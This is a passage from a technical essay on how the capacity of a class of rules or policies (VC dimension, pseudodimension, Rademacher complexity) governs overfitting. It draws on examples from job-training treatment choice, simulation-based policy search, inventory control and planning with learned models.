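Putting in the Sauer bound turns this into √(2d·ln(en/d)/n). *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) uses this form, multiplied by a constant M for the scale of the outcomes. For the agency's 1,000 records:

| Class of rules | VC dimension | Answer patterns | R | Apparent rise in employment from a useless programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way cut-offs on one variable | 1 | 1,001 | at most 0.12 | at most 6 points |
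| Linear rules in ten variables | 11 | at most 2 × 10²⁶ | at most 0.35 | at most 17 points |
| All rules | infinite | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | exactly 1 | 50 points |

The value in the last row doesn't come from the formula, which gives 1.18 even though no score can exceed 1. If no two applicants have identical covariates, then for any sequence of coin flips there is a rule that matches it perfectly, so the supremum is always 1. An agency that searched all rules would find one that appears to raise employment from 50% to 100%, whether or not the programme works.

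The other two figures are upper limits, and the one for cut-offs is loose. Adding up the coin flips in order of earnings makes a random walk, and the known average for the maximum of such a walk gives an R of about 0.05. A single rule's score on noise has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the best cut-off scores on average about 1.56 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of ten or eleven independent rules would give the same result. The class has 1,001 patterns, but most are nearly identical because neighbouring cut-offs disagree about only one applicant.

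Unlike the VC dimension, R also depends on the applicants. Suppose the ten covariates all record the same thing, such as earnings in ten currencies. Linear rules in ten variables still have a VC dimension of 11, but on these records they can only divide applicants at a single earnings cut-off, in either direction, and the bound on R drops from 0.35 to 0.12. Similarly, the class of all rules is small if the agency knows only each applicant's sex and whether they finished school. There are then four kinds of applicant and sixteen rules, and R is at most 0.07.

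Computing R in advance requires only the covariates and some coin flips, not anyone's true outcome. However, each new set of coin flips requires another full search for the best-scoring rule. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan wanted to use R as a penalty on complicated classes, but judged these repeated searches impractical for most of the classes they cared about.

Neither measure depends on how hard the agency searches, and neither does a count of options. If the agency draws fifty linear rules at random before looking at the records and keeps the best of them, the expected score on noise is at most 0.09, compared with 0.35 for a solver that finds the best of all linear rules. To get the smaller figure, the agency has to treat the fifty rules as the class, which it can do only because it drew them without looking at the records.

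### One parameter and unlimited capacity

The capacity of a class of rules can far exceed its number of adjustable settings. The two happen to be equal for one-way cut-offs, which have one setting and a VC dimension of 1, and for linear rules in ten variables, which have eleven settings (ten weights and a cut-off) and a VC dimension of 11. But the class "train the applicant if sin(αx) is positive", where x is a single covariate and α is the only setting, has an infinite VC dimension.

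To see why, we can place applicants at x = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and write α as 2πθ, with θ between 0 and 1. Each doubling of x shifts the binary digits of θx one place to the left, and whole turns of the circle don't change a sine. The sine for the i-th applicant is therefore positive if the i-th binary digit of θ is 0 and negative if it is 1. An extra 1 after the last digit used keeps any of the sines from being exactly zero. Any pattern of 1,000 answers, or of any other finite length, can be written as the digits of θ, so the class can fit it with a single parameter.

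A class can also look complicated and have low capacity. The rule "train everyone who earned less than a + b + c" has three parameters, but only their sum matters, so it is an ordinary cut-off. A class of five fixed polynomials has a VC dimension of at most 2, however high their degree.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, used the sine class to argue that VC dimension doesn't measure simplicity, since a family with one parameter is surely simple. Tom Sterkenburg, in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, replies that the class is as complex as a class can be, because it can fit every configuration of the data. He also argues that VC dimension is more robust than the simplicity of an individual rule, which depends on the language used to write it. Any rule that is short in one language is long in some other language. The VC dimension of a class depends only on the outputs of its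 rules, so rewriting the rules in another language can't change it. He considers VC dimension a plausible notion of simplicity, but doesn't claim it is the only reasonable one.

The robustness has a limit, because redescribing the *data* can change the dimension. The philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out that treating each pair of observations as a single one lowers the dimension. Sterkenburg answers in the 2025 continuation of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that this also leaves the learner with fewer observations, so the relation between capacity and sample size is unchanged.

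Rounding is a harsher case because it changes what the rules can distinguish without changing the number of records. If the agency records earnings in whole dollars up to $20,000, the sine rules can produce at most 80 million patterns on 1,000 applicants, because a rule's answer for an applicant with earnings x changes only 2x times as α goes once around the circle. The VC dimension falls from infinity to 20 or less, and R falls to at most 0.19, well under the limit for linear rules in ten variables. So "infinite capacity" can depend on decimal places that no agency would collect. This doesn't refute Sterkenburg, since rounding changes the problem.

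In his argument, simplicity is also a property of the class alone, so the guarantee for a winning rule depends on which rules were searched. Suppose the agency searches all rules and the winner happens to be a plain cut-off at $9,000. The cut-off gets the guarantee for all rules, which is worthless. If the agency had searched only cut-offs, the same rule would have a decent guarantee.

### Empirical welfare maximization

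Economists call the agency's procedure *empirical welfare maximization*. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) developed it in *Who Should Be Treated?* for policies where law, ethics or politics limits which rules a government may use. They estimate a rule's welfare by averaging the outcomes of people whose treatment in the trial matched what the rule prescribes, with each outcome weighted by one over the probability of getting that treatment. They then pick the rule with the highest estimate. When the trial assigned treatment by a fair coin flip, this estimate equals the average outcome plus the agency's Û, so the two methods choose the same rule.

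Their main result concerns regret. Let v be the VC dimension of the class and κ the smallest probability with which the trial assigned anyone to either treatment, and let outcomes lie between −M/2 and M/2. Then for every population that fits this description,

Expected regret ≤ C·(M/κ)·√(v/n)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. They also prove a limit on what anyone could achieve. With at least 16v records, every method of choosing a rule, however clever, has some population on which its expected regret is at least

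½·e^(−2√2)·M·√(v/n) ≈ 0.03·M·√(v/n)

So no method's worst-case regret can shrink faster than √(v/n). This is the strongest argument for using VC dimension to measure how badly a search can go wrong. To halve its worst-case regret, an agency has to collect four times as many records or cut the dimension to a quarter, whatever statistical method it uses.

The rate for worst-case expected regret is much better established than its level. For linear rules in ten variables and 1,000 records, the lower limit is 0.006, or 0.3 percentage points of employment. Expected regret is never more than the largest expected gap, because the best rule's error averages zero. Symmetrization bounds that gap by 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, or 35 points, which is the upper limit. The worst case lies between these two limits, which differ by a factor of more than 100. Even getting R below 0.05 by this formula would take about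 88,000 records.

In a review of this literature, *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) suggests that whether the best rule in the class is the right comparison depends on what the policymaker would do with unlimited data. If she would still use a linear rule because the public has to be able to understand it, the guarantee covers everything she cares about, but if she would switch to a more flexible rule, the guarantee leaves out the approximation error.

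If a covariate varies continuously and every rule is allowed, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is the same for any sample size. This theorem, by the economist Jörg Stoye, is the starting point of Tetenov's 2017 lecture slides, *Treatment choice with many covariate values*. No future applicant exactly matches a past one, and without assumptions about how the effect varies, near matches are uninformative. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan note that in this setting, ignoring the data and assigning people by coin toss is optimal in the worst case.

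### Which populations are the worst case?

The bad population in Tetenov's sketch of the lower limit contains only v kinds of people. For each kind, the treatment either helps or harms by the same amount, γ, and the analyst doesn't know which. With eleven kinds and 1,000 records, there are about 91 records of each, so an average over one kind has a standard deviation of about 0.105. The proof sets γ to √(11/1000), which is also about 0.105. If the effects were much larger, the analyst could tell from the records which kinds the treatment helps, and if they were much smaller, mistakes would make little difference.

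Real populations rarely look like this, and Opocher notes that the examples behind such limits are often degenerate. Tetenov gives a faster rate for cases where the ideal rule is in the class and few people have effects close to zero. Expected regret then shrinks at least as fast as (v/n) to the power (1+α)/(2+α), where a larger α means fewer people near zero. If the effect changes steadily with a covariate that is spread evenly over the population, α is 1 and the power is two thirds. For v = 11 and n = 1,000, this lowers the figure from 0.105 to 0.049, ignoring constants. If the effect jumps from clearly harmful to clearly helpful, α can be arbitrarily large and the figure approaches 0.011, even though the VC dimension is unchanged.

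An infinite VC dimension can also reflect only a worst case. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan consider scholarships where the grade a student needs rises with her parents' income, along any rising curve the school chooses. Students who lie along a rising line can be shattered, because the curve can pass just above one and just below the next while still rising. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension, and if all students lay on such a line, it would be as bad as the class of all rules. But if grades and income are unrelated, the longest rising line through 1,000 students passes through only about 58 of them, and the class can shatter no larger group. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove that if the covariates have a bounded density, meaning that people don't pile up on a line or at a point, the regret of empirical welfare maximization shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). This rate is slow, but a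 bound based on the VC dimension alone would not show that regret shrinks at all.

They also ran a simulation that is a fair test of the measure. Of five covariates, only two help to decide whom to treat. One search could use cut-offs on all five, and another could use cut-offs on any two. Counting patterns gives the five-covariate class a regret bound more than 40% higher. Its regret was higher at every sample size they tried, but restricting the search to two covariates reduced regret by only 6% on average. The capacity bound ranked the two classes correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference, roughly as one should expect from a guarantee that has to hold for every population.

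### The job-training records

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to an American trial of job training under the Job Training Partnership Act. Tetenov's slides give results for 11,204 adults, two thirds of whom were randomly assigned to the programme. The outcome is earnings over the following 30 months, and the covariates are years of education and earnings before the programme. Assignment raised earnings by an average of $1,157, with a 95% confidence interval from $513 to $1,801, and cost $774 per person assigned.

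| Rule | Share assigned | Estimated gain per applicant | Share assigned, counting cost | Estimated gain, net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $383 |
| Best cut-off on each covariate | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Best linear rule | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Wherever a flexible regression finds a gain | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

The first three rows come from searches over limited classes (the first class has only one member). The last row comes from estimating the effect separately for each combination of education and earnings, with no limit on the shape of the rule.

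The estimated gain rises substantially down the table. But these are proxy scores, computed on the same records used to choose the rules, and they would tend to rise this way even if the programme helped everybody equally. The confidence intervals are also wide. The linear rule's runs from $592 to $2,225, or from −$107 to $1,532 after subtracting costs. The linear rule differs from assigning everyone only in leaving out a tenth of applicants, so for the difference of $251 per applicant to be real, the programme must cut those people's earnings by about $2,500 each. If their earnings vary as much as everyone else's, that estimate has a standard error of around $1,000, even before accounting for the search having picked this tenth because the programme's estimated effect on them was poor.

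The linear rule probably deserves more trust than the regression's rule, since linear rules in two variables have a VC dimension of only 3 and there are more than eleven thousand records. But the slides don't test any of the rules on fresh applicants, so this table doesn't show the actual gaps. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan reanalyzed the same trial using a sequence of increasingly flexible boundaries, and held out a quarter of the sample to choose among them. This is a form of structural risk minimization, which comes up again with planning. Their method chose a boundary with a single kink, one step more flexible than a straight line, over the more flexible ones.

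### Errors that a simpler class leaves in place

In a randomized trial, the agency knows the probability that each applicant got a place, and outcomes come on a scale it can average. In other settings, the score itself may depend on estimates. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study outcomes that have an order but no natural distances, such as self-rated health from "poor" to "excellent". They value a rule by whom it makes strictly better off and whom it doesn't, with separate weights for the two groups. Each person's outcome is observed either with the treatment or without it, never both, so even unlimited data would only confine the probability of benefit to a range. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret over that range.

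The bound on the excess regret has four terms, apart from a negligible remainder. The first is √(VC/n). The second is the error in the estimated probability of treatment multiplied by the error in the estimated outcome probabilities. The last two arise because the method needs a smooth approximation in place of sharp maximums and minimums. Making the approximation more exact shrinks one of these terms and increases the other. A smaller class of rules reduces only the first term.

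The simulations support this. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of computing the score, always searching the same class (decision trees with two levels of yes/no questions) on samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000. Based on capacity alone, we would expect no difference between them. Yet when the outcome and treatment models were fairly inaccurate, the two methods that corrected the score for model error had much lower regret than the two that didn't. With accurate models and 5,000 records, the advantage disappeared, and the uncorrected scores could perform slightly better because they were less noisy.

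They then used 8,319 responses to a 2022 US Census Bureau survey to ask which owners of retirement accounts should hold one through their employer, with self-rated health as the outcome. The answer depended heavily on the minimum probability of benefit that justifies treatment, which follows from the weights on the two groups. Raising this threshold from 25% to 30% cut the share of people the corrected method would assign to treatment from about 80% to 50%. The threshold is part of the definition of true value, so someone has to choose it before the gap can be measured.

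## Choosing a strategy by simulation

The agency can use each of the 1,000 records from the job-training trial to score every rule it might adopt. Policies that act over many steps lose this advantage. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, give the example of an elevator controller. The designer has a simulator that generates random passengers and tracks how long each one waits, and she wants the policy (Kearns and colleagues say "strategy") with the shortest waits. The controller can see only which call buttons people have pressed. An MDP in which the agent has only such partial observations is called a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP.

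Suppose one policy sends an idle elevator car up and another sends it down. After one step the car is at a different floor under each policy, and soon it carries different passengers. A thousand simulated runs of the first policy therefore contain almost no information about the second.

A policy's *return* on one run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead usually multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. The true value U is the policy's average return over infinitely many runs, and the proxy Û is its average over the runs the designer simulates. Suppose she simulates each policy separately, returns lie between 0 and 1, and she wants 95% confidence that every Û is within 0.1 of its U. A thousand policies then need about 530 runs each, or 530,000 in total, and this total grows slightly faster than the number of policies. By contrast, the amount of data in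 the agency's records had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

### Trajectory trees

Kearns and colleagues get the logarithm back by simulating the actions that a policy could have taken as well as those it does take. With two possible actions, the method works like this:

1. Put the start state, and what the controller observes there, at the root of a tree.
2. Call the simulator twice from the root, once for each action. Each call returns a next state, an observation and a reward, and the two results become the root's two children.
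3. Do the same from each child, and continue down to depth H, the horizon. Discounting makes any rewards beyond H too small to matter.
4. To score a policy, start at the root and follow the branch for the action it picks given the observations so far. Continue to the bottom and add up the discounted rewards along the path.
5. Build m trees independently. A policy's average score over the m trees is its Û.

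Every policy traces a path through every tree, so a tree can serve the same purpose as a record in the trial. If a policy is fixed in advance, its path has the same probabilities as an ordinary run, because the designer could have simulated that path first and filled in the rest of the tree afterwards. Policies share trees, so their errors are correlated, but the finite-class bound still holds.

The theorem for a finite class follows directly. If there are N policies and no return exceeds V in size, then

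m = O((V/ε)² · ln(N/δ))

trees are enough for every Û to be within ε of its U, with probability at least 1 − δ. (The O hides a constant.) The policy with the highest Û then has a regret of at most 2ε. In the example above, 530 trees are enough for a thousand policies, and 875 for a million.

Each tree takes many simulator calls, though. A full tree of depth 10 takes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046. For a thousand policies, the trees take 1.1 million calls in total, compared with 5.3 million for separate runs. For a million policies, they take 1.8 million, compared with nearly 9 billion. But at a horizon of 50, a single tree takes more than 2 × 10¹⁵ calls, and separate runs take far fewer for either list of policies.

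The designer can avoid much of this computation by building the trees lazily. If she improves a policy through a series of small changes, she needs to simulate a branch only when a policy she is testing reaches it, so scoring each new policy takes at most H calls per tree.

Kearns and colleagues also consider a much weaker simulator that always starts from the beginning and takes random actions. A random run of H two-way choices agrees with any given policy with probability 1/2^H, which is about one in a thousand for ten steps. Averaging over the runs that agree with a policy still gives uniform convergence, but the number of runs needed again grows exponentially with the horizon. Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) gives algorithms whose data requirements grow only polynomially with the horizon, but their guarantees are more restricted.

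### Counting reward patterns

When there are infinitely many policies, Kearns and colleagues count behaviours, as the agency did with its cut-offs. With two actions, a deterministic policy is a yes/no rule applied to the history of observations, so a class of policies has an ordinary VC dimension, d. For example, if the controller compares a weighted sum of its current observations with a cut-off, d is the number of adjustable parameters.

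Two policies can get different returns on a tree only if they choose different actions at some node of it. The number of distinct patterns of returns on m trees is therefore at most the number of distinct patterns of actions on all the nodes. There are about m·2^H nodes where a policy has to choose, so the Sauer bound gives

reward patterns ≤ (em·2^H/d)^d

With d = 5, H = 10 and m = 1,000, the quantity in brackets is about 557,000, and the natural logarithm of the whole expression is about 66. If the policies could make each tree's return high or low independently of the others, there would be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and the logarithm would be at least 693.

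Doubling the horizon to 20 squares the 2^H but raises the logarithm only from 66 to 101. This is why the horizon enters the theorem for infinite classes as a multiplier and not as an exponent:

m = O((V/ε)² · (H·d + ln(1/δ)))

With returns between −1 and 1, the earlier formula based on the number of patterns bounds the expected gap at 0.73 for 1,000 trees. Getting this bound below 0.1 takes about 70,000 trees at a horizon of 10 and 99,000 at a horizon of 20. If the trees are full, the longer horizon would raise the number of simulator calls from 143 million to about 208 billion.

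VC dimension is defined for yes/no functions, but returns are numbers, so the usual replacement is the *pseudodimension*. A class of numerical functions shatters a set of cases if each case can be given a threshold such that, for every way of dividing the cases into two groups, some function in the class is above the thresholds on one group and below them on the other. The pseudodimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Shattering m trees requires at least 2^m reward patterns, and for d = 5 and H = 10 the count above is smaller than 2^m once m exceeds 76. So although the policies have a VC dimension of 5, the pseudodimension of their returns could be as high as 76 over 10 steps and 130 over 20.

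The same argument covers any finite number of actions. Kearns and colleagues replace one choice among 2^k actions with k successive yes/no choices, which makes the horizon k times longer. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) reaches a similar result by using the policies' Natarajan dimension to bound the pseudodimension of their values on trees. Neither method works for infinitely many actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. A finite number of yes/no choices can't distinguish all the angles.

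### Fixing the random numbers in advance

A trajectory tree is large because it simulates chance separately on every branch. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) draws the random numbers in advance and reuses them for every policy. It writes the simulator as a function g(s, a, p), which gives the next state from the current state s, the action a and a random number p between 0 and 1. If an action leads to one state a third of the time and to another otherwise, g can return the first state when p is at most 1/3 and the second when p is larger.

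A *scenario* is a start state and a list of random numbers p₁, …, p_H, one for each step. Once the designer has drawn a scenario, any remaining randomness in a run comes from the policy's own choices. She draws m scenarios, runs every policy on all of them and averages each policy's returns. Each elevator controller then faces the same passengers, arriving at the same times.

A scenario contains all the information in a trajectory tree, since it fixes where any sequence of actions would lead. But at a horizon of 50, a thousand scenarios take up only 50,000 random numbers, and scoring a policy on them takes 50,000 steps. Full trees would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ nodes. Ng and Jordan point out that the proof for trees carries over unchanged. With two actions, the number of scenarios needed is polynomial in the VC dimension and the horizon, and doesn't depend on how many states there are or how complicated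 the environment is. (The designer still has to find the best-scoring policy, which can be hard.)

The method assumes that the designer can supply the simulator's random numbers. This is usually easy with a computer program, because she can replace its random number generator, but impossible with a physical test rig, even one that she can reset to any position.

Ng and Jordan tested PEGASUS on a simulated bicycle, with a goal one kilometre away. The policy set the handlebar torque and the rider's lean, each as a weighted sum of fifteen features, for a total of thirty weights. They chose the weights using only 30 scenarios of 500 steps. They repeated the search ten times and tried each of the ten resulting policies on 50 rides. The policies' median distances travelled to the goal ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 kilometres, and the longest of all 500 rides was also about 1.07. An earlier method had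 typically needed about 7 kilometres. The policies worked well on new rides even though there were as many weights as scenarios, which might have been expected to cause severe overfitting.

### A worthless button with a perfect score

The bicycle's actions are continuous, so the two-action theorem doesn't apply to it. Ng and Jordan show that a simple class of policies does not guarantee uniform convergence in such cases. Their example is like a machine with infinitely many buttons. Each button pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then the game ends. The policies are "always press button 1", "always press button 2" and so on. This class seems about as simple as one with infinitely many actions can be, and every policy in it has a true value of zero.

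One correct simulator gives a score of −1 if p is at most 0.5 and +1 otherwise, whichever button the player presses. All the policies then get the same score on any set of scenarios, and that score approaches zero as the number of scenarios grows.

A second correct simulator gives each button its own set of losing numbers. Each set consists of finitely many intervals between 0 and 1, with fractions as endpoints and a total length of exactly one half. There are infinitely many such sets, and the simulator uses every one of them for some button. However many random numbers the designer has drawn, some button's losing set misses them all. That button wins in every scenario, so its Û is 1 while its U is 0. The gap is 1 even with a billion scenarios. (Her regret is zero, since no other button is any better.)

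The policies and the game are the same in both cases, and only the simulator's code differs. A capacity measure that depends only on the policies has the same value for both searches, so it can't predict both gaps.

Ng and Jordan also tried a mild version of this. An agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid with walls, and 20% of its moves went in a random direction. It had eight possible observations and could move in four directions, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 policies, and they scored every one. In a second set of trials, they scrambled the random numbers differently for each combination of state and action. The probabilities stayed the same, but the chosen policies were somewhat worse. The difference was small, as they expected for a small finite class. The finite-class bound holds for any correct simulator.

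They conclude that the relevant set of functions is the composition of the policies with the simulator. Each function in this set gives the next state from the current state and the random number when the agent follows a particular policy in the class. They prove uniform convergence for infinite sets of actions under two main conditions. First, the set of functions must have bounded pseudodimension for each coordinate of the next state. Second, the functions and the reward must be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple, B, of that change. The number of scenarios needed is polynomial in the pseudodimension, the horizon and the logarithm of B.

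The continuity condition looks like a technicality. However, a simple example shows that a bounded dimension is not enough without it.

### The spike functions

*Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2006) constructs an environment with no randomness after the start. The state s is a number between −1 and 1, and an action adds a number between −2 and 2 to it. If the sum falls outside the state's range, the state stops at the nearest limit. The reward is the state itself. For any function f with values between −1 and 1, the policy "add f(s) − s" moves the state from s to f(s), so following the policy applies f repeatedly.

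Each policy in their class comes from a finite set T of numbers between 0 and 1. Let ε₁ be a small positive number, |T| the number of points in T, and h = ε₁/|T|. The function f_T is then

- −1 if x is negative,
- 0 if x is zero,
- −min(h, distance from x to the nearest point of T) if x is positive.

To the right of zero, the graph is flat at height −h, just below the axis, except for a narrow spike at each point of T that rises to touch the axis. The table shows runs from three starting points for T = {0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8}, with ε₁ = 0.04 (so h = 0.01) and γ = 0.9.

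| Start | State after one step | After two steps | From then on | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 (in T) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.605 | −0.005 | −1 | −1 | −7.50 |
| 0.500 | −0.010 | −1 | −1 | −7.61 |

After one step the three runs look almost the same. The second step turns a difference of 0.005 into a difference of 1, and the state never recovers. A reward of −1 at every step from the second onwards adds up to −γ²/(1 − γ), which is −8.1.

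The rewards after one step are easy to estimate. For any positive start, all the functions in the class lie between −ε₁ and 0. A set with more points gives a function more spikes, but they are shorter, and the function's total rise and fall never exceeds 2ε₁. This limits how many times a function can alternate between high and low values that differ by a fixed margin. The *fat-shattering dimension*, a version of the pseudodimension that requires such a margin, is therefore finite for every margin, which is enough for uniform convergence. With enough runs, the average one-step reward in the simulations is close to its true average for every policy at once.

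With two steps, the VC dimension becomes infinite. Applying f_T twice to a positive start gives 0 if the start is in T and −1 if it isn't, so the simple class becomes the class of indicators of all finite sets. This class can shatter any finite collection of starts, because the designer can choose T to be any subset of them.

So a designer who simulates 100 runs can put all 100 starts into T and get a perfect score. Her policy can still do badly on new runs. Suppose the start is equally likely to be any of 10,000 numbers that someone has drawn at random and kept secret. A policy with all 10,000 in T would never fall to −1. The designer has seen at most 100 of them, and any finite set she picks has no chance of containing any of the others. At least 99% of new runs therefore end at −1, and her regret is about 8. With more secret numbers, her regret gets closer to 8.1.

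No cleverer way of using the runs would help. Bartlett and Tewari prove that for any method of choosing a policy from n observed starts, and for any n, there is a distribution of starts on which

expected regret ≥ γ²/(1 − γ) − 2ε₁

Unlike the agency's worst case, which improved as its records accumulated, this one does not improve. The highest-scoring policy can't do much worse than this limit either, because the designer can estimate the first two rewards accurately and the later ones total at most 8.1.

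Both earlier theorems still hold. The result for two actions doesn't cover this environment, where the agent can add any number to the state. Ng and Jordan's result for infinitely many actions requires continuity, and the guarantee no longer applies because the spike functions have a single discontinuity at zero, where they jump from −1 to 0. The simulator only adds two numbers and cuts off the result, so this time the complexity isn't hidden in its code.

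The example depends on exact arithmetic. If each move had a random error much larger than ε₁, no policy could hold the state at exactly zero, and all the policies would do about equally badly, so regret would be small. Real machines have such errors, so an elevator designer need not worry about this particular class. But small differences that grow from step to step are common in physical systems, and a capacity measure that covers only one step doesn't account for them.

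### A class with pseudodimension 1

Bounding the pseudodimension of the policy class is not enough either, although this is a stricter limit than bounding its fat-shattering dimension: a class can have a finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin and still have an infinite pseudodimension. Bartlett and Tewari show this with a second class, which they admit is more contrived, whose pseudodimension is 1.

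The policy uses the state to store information between steps. Every finite set T has its own code number, smaller than some tiny ε₂. In the first step, the policy moves from a positive start x to a negative number whose binary digits alternate between those of x and those of the code. For example, 0.101 and 0.011 combine into 0.100111. In the second step, the policy separates the digits to recover x and T, then moves the state to 1 if x is in T and to 0 otherwise. The state stays there from then on.

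For positive x, the functions in this class differ only by a constant that depends on the code, so if one is higher than another at some start, it is higher at every start. Shattering two points would require functions that cross, so the pseudodimension is 1, the same as for a single adjustable constant. After two steps, the class again contains the indicators of all finite sets, and every method has worst-case regret of at least γ²/(1 − γ) − ε₂.

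### Limiting the computation in each step

The first class needs another spike for every point in T, and the second needs infinitely many digits. Bartlett and Tewari's fix excludes both classes by limiting the computation in each step. They assume that d real numbers specify a policy, and that choosing the action, finding the next state and finding the reward each take at most τ operations. An operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison.

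A simulated run of H steps is then one long calculation with at most 6τH operations. A known theorem limits the pseudodimension of any function with d parameters that a computer can calculate in a given number of operations. Applied to the return of the whole run, it gives

pseudodimension ≤ 4d(6τH + 3)

Since this is finite, uniform convergence follows without any continuity condition. The limit also excludes the sine rules from the agency's problem, because no fixed number of arithmetic operations computes a sine exactly for every input. Even with a billion states, looking up an MDP's next state in a table takes only about sixty comparisons, plus a few more for the choice of action.

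The limit is finite but very large. With d = 10 parameters, τ = 100 operations and a horizon of H = 50, it is 1,200,120. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, returns can be as high as 10, and the paper's sample-size formula then requires about 6 × 10¹³ simulated runs to guarantee that every Û is within 0.1 of its U. The bicycle policies had thirty weights and a horizon of 500, so their limit would be about 36 million even at 100 operations per step. Ng and Jordan used only 30 scenarios, so the bound is useless for predicting how the bicycle would do on new rides.

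Much of the excess comes from allowing for any calculation of that length, including ones that pack as much information as possible into the digits of each number. The count of operations doesn't reflect that the riding policies came from a smooth formula with hand-picked features, or that gradient ascent found the weights.

### The capacity of policy and environment together

In all these results, the capacity of the returns controls the gap, and the returns depend on both the policies and the environment. Composing the two usually raises the capacity, but it can also keep it low. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (Xie, Ma and Xin, 2024) studies a shop that must decide how much stock to order each period. If the shop's orders don't affect demand, a record of past demand works like one of Ng and Jordan's scenarios, and the shop can replay it against any ordering policy. The shop has N such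 records, each T periods long, and picks the policy with the lowest average cost per period. The bounds in the table leave out constants.

| Ordering policy | Parameters | Pseudodimension of the costs | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order up to a fixed level S every period | 1 | at most 2 | √(1/N) |
| Order up to S only when stock falls to s | 2 | at most of order log T | √(log T / N) |
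| Order up to a separate level in each period | T | at least of order T | √(1/N) |

The third class has by far the most parameters and the largest pseudodimension, but its bound doesn't grow with the horizon. Only the two-parameter class has a gap that can grow with the horizon, and Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on it that nearly matches the upper bound.

The difference comes from how past orders affect today's stock. Under the two-parameter policy, a slightly different minimum order size can change the date of one order and therefore the dates of all later ones. For a single demand record, varying the minimum order size can change the sequence of order dates about T² times. With a separate level for each period, today's stock depends only on the most recent order that was large enough to matter and on the sales since then. Levels set before that order no longer have any effect,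 unlike in the spike example, where a second step magnified tiny differences. The pseudodimension does not reflect this because it counts differences of any size. Xie and colleagues get the better bound from the fat-shattering dimension of the stock levels. With stock levels scaled to lie between −1 and 1, this dimension is at most 2/m + 1 for a margin of m, however long the horizon.

In simulations with 20 demand records and horizons from 20 to 100 periods, the chosen policy's regret did not increase with the horizon for any of the three classes, as the bounds predicted. Demand came in whole units, which removes the dependence on T for the two-parameter class as well. But the class with T parameters had the highest regret, followed by the two-parameter class and then the one-parameter class, which is the order a plain count of parameters would give.

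With few records, a smaller class could also be the better choice overall. Xie and colleagues compared the two-parameter policy with a version that sets the minimum order size by a textbook formula and learns only S. In most of their settings, the simpler version had lower costs on new demand until the number of records passed a threshold, even though the best two-parameter policy was better than any policy in the simpler class.

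The result for the third class requires that the shop pay only for the goods when it places an order. If it also pays a fixed fee for each order, a slight change in the levels can change how many orders it places, and the fat-shattering dimension can then grow in proportion to T, even though the policies and demand records are the same. The shop therefore has to know its delivery charges to know which capacity applies. In general, a designer needs to know how the environment responds to her policies before she can say how large her search is.

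## Planning ahead with a learned model

An elevator designer with an exact simulator can shrink the proxy's errors by running more simulations, but this doesn't work for an agent that knows its environment only from past records, because extra computation doesn't add records. The standard approach is *certainty-equivalence planning*, in which the agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from its records, then finds the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) treats this method as an application of trajectory trees. Here the proxy Û is a policy's value in the estimated model, and the true value U is that policy's value in the real environment.

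Suppose a courier can stay in her district, which pays 0.6 per shift, or transfer to another. A transfer pays 0.5 for the first shift. After that, the new district either always pays 1 per shift or always pays nothing. She discounts each later shift by a factor of 0.99, so staying is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. Two colleagues have transferred, and both now earn 1 per shift. Her estimated model therefore gives a transfer a 100% chance of success and a value of 0.5 + 99 = 99.5, so she transfers. If the real chance is one half, the true value is 50. The gap between the estimated and true values is then 49.5, and her regret relative to staying is 10.

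If she had planned with a discount factor of 0.1, she would have stayed. With any discount factor below 0.2, she would stay whatever the past transfer records showed, because even certain success would not make up for the lower pay in the first shift. Her option class contains one policy when the discount factor is below 0.2 and two when it is above. The smaller class protects her from misleading records, but it can also lead to high regret. If the real chance of success were 0.9, staying would have a regret of 29.6.

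### How the horizon limits the possible plans

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) formalized this observation as a theorem in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They separate the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the definition of true value, from the planning discount factor γ, which the agent can set freely. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means 10 steps and 0.99 means 100.

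Fix the states, the actions and the rewards, and let the transition probabilities be anything at all. Some policies are optimal at γ for at least one choice of transition probabilities. A planner that uses γ always returns one of these policies, whatever its data look like, so they form its option class. The theorem describes how this class grows:

- *At γ = 0 it contains a single policy.* Only the immediate reward counts, and the agent already knows the rewards. It takes the best-paying action in every state (assuming no ties), and the transition probabilities make no difference.
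- *Raising γ never removes a policy.* Suppose a policy is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.9. Now slow that environment down, so that at each step the state stays the same with probability 10/11 and otherwise changes as before. At γ = 0.99, every policy is worth exactly ten times as much in the slow environment as it was in the original one at 0.9. The ranking is unchanged, so the same policy is optimal.
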